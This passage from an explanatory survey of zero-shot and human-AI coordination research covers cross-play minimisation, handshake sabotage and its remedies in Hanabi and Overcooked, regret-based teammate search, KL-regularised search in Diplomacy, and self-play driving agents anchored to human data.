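The second run therefore learns action 2, which ordinary self-play would find only about half the time. A third run would score 1 by repeating either action already learned and 0.5 by playing action 3, so it would not learn a new action. Leaving out action 3 does no harm here, because every action earns 1 with a partner who plays it.

Sarkar and colleagues derive the objective from the benefit of adding a convention to the population. Suppose that each future partner will play with whichever member of the population suits it best. Adding π then raises the expected score by at least

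p(π) [ J(π, π) − J(π, π*) ],

where p(π) is the probability that a future partner follows π. If 40% of people play action 2, adding it to a population that contains only action 1 gains at least 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

Training agents to score low in cross-play can produce conventions that more random seeds would miss. In the game Blind Bandits, two players each move left or right several times without seeing each other's moves. With three moves each, they earn a reward S if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left. They earn a reward G if the first player starts with right, the second ends with right, and every other move is left. Random players earn S in a quarter of games and G in one of 64, so self-play nearly always settles on S unless G is far larger.

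Rewarding partners for acting differently does not solve this problem, because many policies earn S through different moves. A population can therefore look varied without containing the convention that earns G. But any two policies that earn S also earn S when paired with each other. With α = 1, once one of them has been found, the others score S − S = 0, while the policy that earns G scores G − 0 = G. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, the second partner consistently learned the policy that earns G.

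Charakorn and colleagues' method likewise found more solutions than earlier methods in several games with more than one goal. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, their population also produced a more robust final agent.

A redundant population can still score higher on the objective. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which players must meet in one of four corners. A population with one policy for each corner has a LIPO score of 36 − 48α, while one with two policies for each of two corners scores 40 − 40α. The second score is higher for every positive α, but an agent trained with that population never practises going to the other two corners.

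### Secret signals and sabotage

A policy can also get a low cross-play score by failing on purpose. Suppose the three-action game starts with each player pressing button A or B, which doesn't affect the reward. The partner found earlier presses A and plays action 1. A new policy always presses B, then plays action 1 if its partner pressed B and action 2 if its partner pressed A.

Two copies of this policy both press B, play action 1 and earn 2. When paired with the earlier partner, it plays action 2 and the pair earns −2. Its objective is 2 + 1 = 3, the same as for a policy that always plays action 2. But its copies cooperate exactly as the earlier partner does, apart from the button they press.

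Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. In Overcooked, a cook could put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A copy of the cook would pick it up, while any other partner would carry on fetching onions. If the plate stayed where it was, the cook could stand idle for the rest of the game. Moving the plate would slow a pair of copies very little.

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, measured how often this happens. For each of four existing agents, they trained new agents to be incompatible with it. In the plain method, the new agent played three quarters of its games with a copy of itself and the rest with the existing agent, where the rewards were reversed. They then counted sabotages, meaning plays of a card that hints had already shown to be unplayable, each of which loses one of the team's three lives.

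| Existing agent | Sabotages per game, plain method | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY | Cross-play between runs, plain method | Cross-play between runs, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours number hints | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 24.09 |
| Favours colour hints | 1.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 10.93 |
| Clone of human players | 2.17 | 0.05 | 6.22 | 21.38 |
| Off-belief learning | 2.04 | 0.09 | 3.39 | 8.33 |

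The plain method's agents scored almost 24 with their own copies and nearly 0 with the agents they had trained against. They also averaged 1.57 sabotages per game with the other three existing agents. They had learned to fail with any agent that was not a copy, so an agent trained with them would mostly learn their signals.

Cui and colleagues propose a remedy, ADVERSITY, that hides from the new agent which partner it has. It builds on off-belief learning, which reinterprets past actions as if a chosen policy had taken them. At each step, training usually pairs the new agent with a copy of itself and gives normal rewards. Sometimes it instead treats the game so far as if the existing agent had played it, takes the partner's next action from that agent and reverses the reward. The probability of this starts at 25% and falls to zero at higher levels. Because the same history can lead to either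 kind of reward, the new agent cannot use it to decide when to fail.

The new agents sabotaged about as often as off-belief agents make mistakes or take risks when playing with copies of themselves. They still cooperated poorly with the agents they had trained against, but now because the two gave hints different meanings. For example, agents trained against the agent that favours number hints consistently used colour hints to mark playable cards.

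The method relies on hidden information. In Hanabi, many different hands fit what a player has seen, so training can choose a hand that makes the partner's past actions sensible. In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen. Two mismatched partners can reach positions that a pair of copies never would, and training has no hidden information to choose that could explain how they got there.

### Mixed play

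CoMeDi removes the incentive to sabotage by making positions from mismatched play part of normal training. It picks a random time in the game. Until then, each player's action at every step comes from either the new policy or the earlier partner, chosen at random. From that time on, both players follow the new policy and earn the normal reward. Only the second part counts for training. The full objective is

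J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β M(π, π*),

where M is the expected return in the second part of these mixed games and β sets its weight.

In the game with buttons, suppose the switch happens right after the players press them. If both presses came from the same policy, the two saboteurs choose the same action and earn 2. If one press came from each policy, the player who sees A plays action 2 and the player who sees B plays action 1, so they earn −2. The saboteurs average 0, while a policy that ignores the buttons and always plays action 2 earns 2. With β = 1, the saboteur scores 3 and the policy that always plays action 2 scores 5.

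The saboteur could avoid this loss by playing action 2 whenever either player had pressed A. But its copies could then cooperate through action 2 as well, which is a new convention.

Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed play on a line of five spaces. On each of two turns, both players must move one or two spaces, and they earn a point if they land on the same space. They lose a little for any distance between them and much more for stepping off the line. The first partner behaved much like a scripted player who prefers moving right. The table describes the second partner for different values of β.

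| β | Self-play score | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Perfect cross-play games | Score with a scripted player who prefers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% | 1.23 |

Without mixed play, the second partner sometimes stepped off the line to lower the cross-play score, but with too much, it copied the first partner in almost a quarter of the games. The best setting gave perfect self-play and the highest score with the scripted player who prefers left, so removing sabotage also made the partner more useful to an outsider.

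Mixed play works only if repeating the signal carries a penalty. If players can press buttons before every action without penalty, two copies can recognise each other again after the switch. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing such signals from the game or penalising their use.

Agents can also sabotage a partner without a signal to identify it. Lauffer and colleagues describe a one-move game in which two partners each give up a little self-play score to do much worse with each other. Mixed play and ADVERSITY still produce this pair, because both work by stopping an agent from recognising its partner, and a one-move game has no earlier move to recognise it by. Requiring every policy to be a best response to some possible partner rules the pair out. Lauffer and colleagues also use this requirement when training attackers.

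### Which conventions people used

Sarkar and colleagues used CoMeDi to build a population of eight partners for each of two Overcooked kitchens. They then trained a final agent by self-play while teaching it to imitate all eight. Twenty-five people recruited through Prolific played two 40-second games with each of four agents in each kitchen. The table gives the average number of soups delivered.

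| Agent's training | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi population | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| The same without mixed play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| Population rewarded for acting differently | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play only | 2.08 | 3.68 |

The CoMeDi agent scored significantly higher than the others in both kitchens (p < 0.001 in Coordination Ring). It also outscored a skilled human partner, who averaged 3.25 in Coordination Ring (p = 0.045), though that average comes from one expert playing with eight other people. Part of its lead may come from skill, since it delivered 5.36 soups in Coordination Ring when paired with a copy of itself, while the self-play agent delivered 3.47 when paired with its own copy.

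The researchers then checked whether people had used the population's conventions. They trained a classifier to identify which of the eight partners each situation in the human games most resembled. For 2,349 of 5,000 situations in Coordination Ring, the classifier assigned one partner a probability above 50%. Half of these situations matched the first partner, which had trained by plain self-play. Another 25% matched the third and 15% the eighth, while three partners were never the best match.

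Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention most often, three the eighth, and two the third. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout. One player matched the eighth in 65% of the clear cases and the first in 27%.

The first partner accounted for a much smaller share of the clear matches in Cramped Room, at 5%. Sixteen people mainly followed the fifth convention, eight the second and one the sixth. A developer who stopped after one self-play run would have found the most common human convention in the other kitchen but missed it in Cramped Room.

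The classifier could only choose among the eight partners, and more than half of the situations matched none of them clearly. The situations also came from games with the CoMeDi agent, which may have drawn people towards conventions it had practised.

The final agent had no memory, so it could break a routine it had established with a person. One participant wrote that "you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while". In Cramped Room, some agents picked up an onion and waited for the person to fetch a plate. If the person didn't, the agent stood still, because no pair in training had ever needed to put the onion down.

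### Searching for teammates the agent serves badly

The methods described so far build the population before training the final agent, so they may produce conventions that the agent could already handle and miss ones that it cannot. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for ad hoc teamwork that looks for teammates the current agent serves badly. It measures this by cooperative regret,

CR(π, π′) = J(π′, BR(π′)) − J(π′, π),

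where π is the agent, π′ is the teammate and BR(π′) is a best response to that teammate. An agent that always plays action 1 in the three-action game has a regret of 0 with a partner who also plays it, and 2 − (−2) = 4 with one who plays action 2. An agent that always plays safe has a regret of 1 with either.

The method alternates between two phases. In the first, it freezes the agent and trains both a new teammate that makes the agent's regret large and a best response to that teammate. In the second, it adds the teammate to the population and trains the agent with partners drawn evenly from that population. Keeping the earlier teammates stops the agent from forgetting how to work with them.

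High regret alone can favour useless teammates. In a small example from the paper, the agent chooses A or B and the teammate chooses X or Y.

| | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the agent plays A with probability p, its regret is 0 with X and 1 − p with Y. A generator that selects teammates for high regret therefore chooses Y, even though no agent can earn more than 1 with Y. Training with Y teaches the agent little about the competent partners it is likely to meet.

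The method therefore adds λ times the return that the teammate can earn with its best response. X then scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − p + λ, so X wins whenever λ is above ¼. In general, the researchers prove that the chosen teammate can earn at least

(λ R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

with its best response, where R_max is the highest return any teammate can earn with a best response and R_min is the lowest any can earn with the current agent.

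A teammate can meet this condition and still sabotage the agent. For example, a robot cook in a narrow kitchen might stop for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its best partner keeps away and the pair cooks well, so the robot counts as competent when competence is measured from the start of the game. But the agent doesn't know to keep away, and once the robot has stopped, no partner can score well with it. The full method therefore measures regret and competence in every situation the teammate reaches, both with its best partner and with the agent.

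The test was a five-round game in which either player could end play with a penalty at any time. Without the competence terms and the wider range of situations, the last teammate was almost certain to end the game in over a third of the 341 possible situations. With them, its probability of ending the game was close to zero in every situation.

In their main experiments, they trained agents for the five original Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game. They tested each agent with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates per game, including self-play agents and hand-written programs. The table gives average returns in Overcooked.

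| Agent's training method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 175 | 252 | 83 | 116 | 107 |
| CoMeDi | 145 | 168 | 72 | 112 | 104 |
| Fictitious co-play | 129 | 182 | 72 | 78 | 83 |
| Teammates that minimise the agent's return | 108 | 259 | 65 | 78 | 36 |

ROTATE also came first in the foraging game. It lost only in Asymmetric Advantages, where practice with hostile teammates is good preparation because each cook can make soup alone. The same practice gave by far the worst result in Forced Coordination, where nobody can serve soup alone.

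When paired with human proxies, ROTATE scored higher than CoMeDi in three of the five kitchens, and CoMeDi scored slightly higher in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit. The only large difference was in Asymmetric Advantages, where ROTATE reached 70% of the proxy's self-play score and CoMeDi reached 43%. The researchers did not test the agents with people.

The most competent teammates are not always the best for training. In Counter Circuit, the agent did best with unfamiliar partners when its training gave a middling weight to teammates' competence. A higher weight made the training teammates easier to work with but left the agent less prepared for unfamiliar ones.

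### Learning when to lead

Even a good population can produce an agent that barely adapts to its partners. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a single best response to many partners often settles into one routine that does reasonably well with all of them. They group partners that cooperate well with one another and train a specialist for each group. During play, their agent predicts what its partner intends to do and chooses a specialist accordingly. It beat a single best response in Overcooked, by a larger margin when the population was larger.

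An agent that chooses the right specialist is still following its partner. If a person is using a poor convention but also knows a better one, the agent should suggest a change. Sriraman and colleagues designed ConventionPlay to teach agents to do this. It first trains partners by self-play, then pairs them all with one another and groups them into conventions according to their scores. Next it trains adaptive partners, each as a best response to only some of the conventions. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners, without being told which kind it is playing with.

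Suppose a partner starts with a convention worth 1 per round, and ten rounds remain. The agent earns 10 by following it. The agent could instead try a convention worth 2 for one round, earning nothing in that round because the partner is still using the first convention. If the partner then switches, the agent earns 9 × 2 = 18 in total. If not, the agent goes back to the first convention and earns 9. Trying the better convention earns more on average if more than one partner in nine switches.

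Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a repeated matching game, a game in which players meet at a landmark, and a manufacturing task in which two players choose a sequence of tools. The table gives normalised scores for the case where each convention has a different value. The adaptive partners in this test could follow only some of the conventions.

| Game | Partners | Fictitious co-play | CoMeDi | ConventionPlay |
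|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 37.4 | 29.0 | 36.6 |
| Matching | Adaptive | 24.0 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 56.5 | 16.6 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks | Adaptive | 53.7 | 21.0 | 66.1 |
| Manufacturing | Fixed | 38.9 | 16.8 | 44.7 |
| Manufacturing | Adaptive | 14.5 | 8.9 | 53.7 |

The ConventionPlay agent had a small loss in the matching game because it spent three to six rounds testing a fixed partner that used the worst convention, while most other agents matched the partner within three. Its largest gain was in manufacturing, where other agents and their adaptive partners often waited for each other to commit to a tool.

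The researchers made these adaptive test partners in the same way as the training partners, which probably favoured their agent. But the agent also did better than the other methods when paired with hand-written adaptive partners. When all conventions were worth the same, there was little to gain from leading, and several simpler methods did as well or better.

### Whether people would use these conventions

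Cross-play minimisation does not favour conventions that people would choose. Sarkar and colleagues' formula for the benefit of a new convention includes p(π), the chance that a future partner follows it, but their training objective leaves this factor out, so action 2 in the three-action game scores 3 whether 40% of people play it or none do. Mixed play makes a partner cooperate in more situations, which rules out some behaviour that people would find absurd, but it cannot identify the conventions people prefer.

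ROTATE grouped the teammates from Counter Circuit by behaviour and found seven recognisable styles. One cook passed onions over the counter, another received them, three specialised in onions but took different routes, and two mostly worked alone. An Overcooked kitchen offers only a few sensible ways to divide the work, so a search that excludes sabotage has a good chance of finding the divisions people use.

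Hanabi has far more possible conventions, and the evidence there is less encouraging. Cui and colleagues paired their agents with the clone of human players. The off-belief agent scored 15.90 with the clone, but the agent trained to be incompatible with it scored 2.23. The agent that favours colour hints scored 13.95, and its incompatible counterpart scored 7.65. Only the counterpart of the agent that favours number hints did about as well as the original, with 9.76 to the original's 9.52. Training a new agent to disagree with an existing one can keep it from learning habits that the existing agent shares with people.

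Sriraman and colleagues propose giving every convention equal weight in training. Doing so raised scores by up to 40% in a test where partners were also spread evenly among the conventions. To find out how people are spread among the conventions, a developer would need records of how they play.

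## Diplomacy: self-play held close to human play

A developer who has records of human play can also use them during self-play to keep an agent close to the conventions people follow. Researchers at Meta developed this approach for the board game Diplomacy after self-play alone produced agents that cooperated badly with human-like players.

### Seven players and no messages

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power in the early twentieth century. The map has 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. On each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, support another unit, or help carry an army across water. Each unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders.

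Support strengthens an attack or a defence, and players may support anyone's units. Only one player can win outright, but few players get far without help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

Conventions are important in Diplomacy. Suppose two players want to attack a third. One has to attack while the other supports, and the support order must name the attacker's exact move. There may be several equally good ways to divide the work, but the attack fails if the players assume different ones.

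Games often end in a draw. Player i then scores Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ², where Cᵢ is that player's number of supply centres and the sum covers all seven players. The scores add up to 100%, so the average is about 14.3%.

### Self-play from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. On each turn of a self-play game, one neural network proposes promising actions for every player, and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. A search then approximates an equilibrium among the proposed actions, and both networks learn from the result.

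In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. But an opponent trained to beat it won about 90% of games, much as the attackers did against KataGo.

Each seven-player game had one copy of one agent and six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human games. The "human-started" agent trained by self-play like DORA, but its networks had first learned from human games. During self-play, its search still chose from actions that the original human-trained network proposed. The table gives the lone agent's average score.

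| Lone agent | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone DORA scored below average against six SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot did even worse against six DORAs. Each agent did badly in a group that had learned to play differently. If one were simply the better player, we would expect it to do well in both tests.

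A second DORA run, using the same algorithm with a different random seed, gives clearer evidence. A lone agent from one run scored only 7.5% or 3.2% among six from the other, depending on which run it came from. The agents in each run had apparently learned conventions incompatible with the other's, as happens with separate self-play runs in Hanabi.

Starting from human data made the agent much better with human-like partners, but its play did not stay human-like. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that this agent correctly predicted only 37.8% of the orders in human games, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

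### Search with a penalty for leaving human play

Jacob and colleagues proposed a search method, piKL, that penalises an agent for moving away from human play. They first train a policy τ by behavioural cloning and freeze it. This is the anchor policy. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ τ), summed over the actions a,

where Q(a) is the expected value of action a and the weight λ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is

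KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) ).

At the maximum, log(π(a)/τ(a)) equals Q(a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every action. The agent's probabilities are therefore

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp( Q(a)/λ ).

If τ gave every action the same probability, this rule would be the same as the one that high entropy regularisation produces in Hanabi. In Diplomacy, the rule depends on human habits as well as the value of each action.

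Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the actions are worth 1 and 2. The odds of the agent choosing the second action are (0.1/0.9) × exp(1/λ).

| Weight λ | Probability of the common action, worth 1 | Probability of the rare action, worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

The agent mostly copies people when the weight is high and almost always takes the better action when it is low. A smaller gain makes the agent less likely to choose the better action. At a weight of 0.1, it would choose the rare action only 23% of the time if that action were worth 1.1 instead of 2.

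If both actions were worth the same, the agent would keep the human probabilities of 90% and 10% at any penalty weight above zero. Likewise, when two ways of cooperating are equally good, the penalty makes the agent follow human convention, choosing each as often as people do.

The value of an action also depends on what others do. In the three-action game, suppose people play actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Two agents start with these probabilities and repeatedly apply the formula with λ = 1, each responding to the other's latest policy. They end up playing action 1 about 92% of the time. With the penalty, every run from this starting point reaches the convention that people prefer, rather than one picked by chance.

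In Diplomacy, piKL considers up to 30 likely actions for each player and looks one turn ahead. It repeatedly computes a policy for every player, samples their actions, and updates its estimate of each action's value. With the penalty weight λ set to 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much as that policy when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, the agent scored slightly higher than search without the penalty and predicted human orders better.

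An agent can therefore become both stronger and more human-like. Jacob and colleagues also found this in chess, where a clone of players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. They suggest that strong players plan ahead in a way that a clone doesn't capture.

### Diplodocus: a range of weights

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues combined this search with self-play to train a Diplomacy agent called Diplodocus. They replaced the single weight with a probability distribution. On each iteration of the search, every player draws a weight from the distribution and follows the policy for that weight. This is like playing against a population in which some players stick to habit and others calculate carefully.

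With a single low weight, the search underestimates how often people make mistakes. In the two-action example, a weight of λ = 0.1 gives the common but worse action a probability of 0.04%. If half the players have a weight of 10 and half have 0.1, that probability rises to about 45%. An agent that plans for this mixture will be ready for both actions.

Diplodocus plays with a low weight, usually 0.0001, while its search allows for other players with weights of up to 0.1. This mixture lies between two extremes. If Diplodocus assumed that everyone else copied the clone exactly, it would learn a best response to the clone, like the Overcooked agent trained with a human model. If it gave every player a weight near zero, its search would be close to DORA's.

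During self-play training, this search replaces DORA's equilibrium search on every turn. The policy network learns from the actions the search selects, and the value network learns what positions are worth when the players are competent but still fairly human-like. The anchor never changes, so the penalty pulls the agent towards human play throughout training.

In training, Diplodocus-Low drew weights of 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High drew weights of 0.01 or 0.1. In games with a varied population of other agents, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High scored 28%, compared with 13% for DORA. But five of the eight agents in that population used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which may have helped both versions.

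### The 200-game tournament

A tournament with people was a better test. Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The participants knew that every game included an agent, but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour instead of by result to discourage cheating.

DORA, the two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot each played 50 games. BRBot had trained as an approximate best response to the cloned policy. The table ranks the 43 participants, both humans and agents, who played at least five games. The Elo rating adjusts for opponents' strength and for which power each player controlled.

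| Player | Rank | Elo rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% |

Two people had higher average scores than Diplodocus, but one played only two games and the other only one. The standard error was four percentage points for both versions of Diplodocus and for BRBot, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players. Its lead over DORA was so large that it was probably not due to chance. DORA still scored close to the average of 14.3%, so its unusual conventions did not make it helpless among people.

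Three expert players then reviewed games without knowing which agent had played in them. Each named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One expert found that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", for example by repeatedly expecting a neighbour not to attack.

BRBot offered support to almost everyone, sometimes for moves that would have made it lose its own supply centres. The same expert pointed out that signalling friendship to every player gives them no information. BRBot may have learned this habit because it worked on the clone, which would make the habit a partner exploit, but the researchers did not test this. Diplodocus matched its support orders to other players' moves more sensibly, but one expert noticed that Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same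 alliance after the other player had declined it.

Later agents have built on the method. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to imitate the policies that piKL computes. In a pool of agents playing without messages, the model scored 23.0%, while Cicero, Meta's next Diplomacy agent, scored 20.8%. The researchers did not test it with people, so the result is weak evidence about human conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues also used a KL penalty to build human proxies for Hanabi.

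### Driving with half an hour of human data

Driving also depends on shared conventions, and agents that train only with copies of themselves may drive closer together than people find comfortable. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) tested whether a KL penalty could prevent this, using short traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each simulated car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road.

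They trained a clone on 30 minutes of driving and added a penalty to ordinary self-play, λ KL(τ ‖ π), with λ = 0.06. The two policies are in the opposite order from piKL, so the penalty falls mainly on neglecting actions that people often take, rather than on taking actions that people seldom take. Jacob and colleagues had found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little in their games.

The table gives results in 10,000 new scenes. In the tests with recorded drivers, the agent controlled one car and all the others repeated their recorded movements.

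| Agent | Collisions with copies of itself | Collisions with recorded drivers | Reached its goal among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14% | 14% | 44% |
| Self-play | 9% | 27% | 67% |
| Self-play with penalty | 6% | 15% | 76% |
| Trained with recorded drivers and penalty | 10% | 11% | 73% |

Ordinary self-play agents crashed three times as often with recorded drivers as with copies of themselves. The penalty almost halved their collisions with recorded drivers and helped them reach their goals more often. The researchers watched some of the games and found that the penalised agents kept more distance from other cars.

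They also concluded that self-play prepared agents better than training directly with the recorded drivers. The goal rates support this, but agents trained with recorded drivers crashed into them less often.

Recorded drivers are an unusual frozen partner because they never brake or swerve in response to the agent. This makes some collisions unavoidable, such as when a recorded car hits the agent from behind. The test also cannot measure how people would react to the agent's driving.

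### How much human data the penalty needs

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with far more self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The reward now included a penalty of 1 for crashing or leaving the road. The researchers varied only the amount of driving used to train the clone. In the table, an at-fault collision is one the agent caused.

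| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference to them. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault rate of 1.6%. The penalty also made crashes less severe, reducing the share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour from 23.3% to 2.0%. The agents also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 64 time steps instead of 38.

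Despite the improvement, agents with the penalty left the road about twice as often. Those with only ten minutes of human data also had more collisions overall than agents with none. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

Even without human data, these self-play agents collided with recorded drivers far less often than the 2024 agents did. The simulators and tests differ, but more training and an explicit penalty for crashing probably explain much of the improvement. Adding human data then corrected behaviour that the reward did not cover, such as driving too fast or squeezing through narrow gaps.

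### When people are worth staying close to

The method needs enough human data to train a useful clone, but the clone doesn't have to be very good. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) kept self-play driving agents close to a large model of human traffic. Their agents scored 0.74 on a realism scale, compared with 0.71 for ordinary self-play. With a much smaller traffic model that scored only 0.64 itself, the agents still reached 0.73.

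Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for actions that were likely under the traffic model. This made the agents' behaviour less varied and did not improve realism when added to the ordinary task reward. An agent can earn such a reward by always choosing the most common action, whereas a KL penalty encourages it to match the whole range of human behaviour.

Self-play can correct a clone's mistakes only if they lower the reward, so the people in the data still need to have good habits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's clone left the road in about 13% to 15% of self-play tests, while the agents that trained with it as an anchor did so in about 4% to 7%. But if most drivers in the data follow the car ahead too closely, and this rarely causes a crash in the simulator, the agent will learn to do the same because it is penalized for departing from the clone.

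The human data behind the anchor also need to resemble the people the agent will meet. If the data come from a country where people drive on the right, the penalty will pull the agent towards the wrong side of the road in Britain. A single anchor describes the average player, so the agent cannot use it to work out which convention a particular partner follows. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to transfer a driving policy to a new city. This can let an agent practise on unfamiliar streets, but the agent cannot learn local habits that neither the map nor the reward reflects.

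## Hanabi: which training partner prepares an agent for human-like play

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far in different games and with different partners, so we cannot rank the training methods by score. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (Dizdarević et al., 2025) allows a direct comparison by having each agent play 1,000 games of Hanabi with the same human proxies. A team that loses all three lives in a game scores 0.

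### Building and checking the proxies

The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. They built two proxies for each number of players, each starting as a clone whose network had a memory. The clones often failed in unfamiliar situations. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%.

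The researchers then improved each clone by self-play, with a KL penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The four resulting proxies each scored 0 in less than 0.5% of games. The two-player proxies averaged about 22.8 points when playing with copies of themselves, and the three-player proxies averaged about 21.0.

Self-play could have replaced human conventions with private ones, so the researchers compared the proxies with people. In games held back from training, the two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's actions, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones they came from. The person's choice was among a proxy's four most likely actions 95% of the time. When a hint token was available, the two-player proxies gave a hint on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. The proxies also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played.

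Developers cannot download the proxies, so they cannot train an agent directly with its test partners. They can train it on the 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games that the researchers released.

### Results with the proxies

The table lists scores for seven training methods. Prediction error measures how badly an agent predicts people's actions in two-player games, so lower is better.

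| Training method | Two-player mean | Two-player median | Prediction error | Three-player mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Self-play held close to a clone | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
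| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| Cloning alone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 |

The clone predicted people's actions best but was by far the worst partner. It had learned from only 1,858 games, so it often met situations it had never seen, and three wrong plays are enough to lose every point. The best response to a clone was almost the opposite, a strong partner but a poor predictor of people's actions. Reinforcement learning taught it to play well, and training with the clone gave it practice with human-style hints, so it could cooperate with people without copying their choices.

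Self-play with a penalty for straying from a clone did much better than cloning alone, but worse than the best-response agent. The penalty worked well in Diplomacy and driving, and the challenge's own proxies were trained the same way with over 50 times as many two-player games. A clone made from the released games may therefore be too weak to guide self-play well. The self-play agent also had a memory, which the best-response agent lacked, so the training partner may not explain the whole difference.

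Fictitious co-play agents trained with 144 partners, saved at four stages of each of 36 self-play runs. Those partners use hint conventions specific to their own runs, and practicing with dozens of such conventions does little to prepare an agent for the ones people use. The researchers trained only one fictitious co-play agent for each number of players, so the scores are less certain than they might seem from the number of games.

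Other-Play usually understood the proxies well enough, and its median score was 19. Its mean was only 13.91 because misunderstandings caused many games to end in 0. If its other games averaged about 19 points, roughly 27% of all its games would have scored 0.

More human data helped a lot. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with a clone of the entire dataset, it averaged 22.59 in two-player games, almost as much as the proxies scored with themselves. But this clone and the proxies learned from the same recordings, so they probably share some errors. An Overcooked agent trained with a clone learned to exploit a similar proxy and did much worse with people, and the same could happen in Hanabi.

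With three players, self-play kept close to a clone's play ranked first among the trained agents, and the best response to a clone fell to third. Even clones trained on the full three-player dataset lost most of their games, and a partner that keeps ending the game early gives an agent little useful practice. Training with a clone of all the three-player games raised the best response's score from 11.89 to 18.80. The ranking omits off-belief learning because the researchers had no trained three-player agent to test.

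### Language models as Hanabi partners

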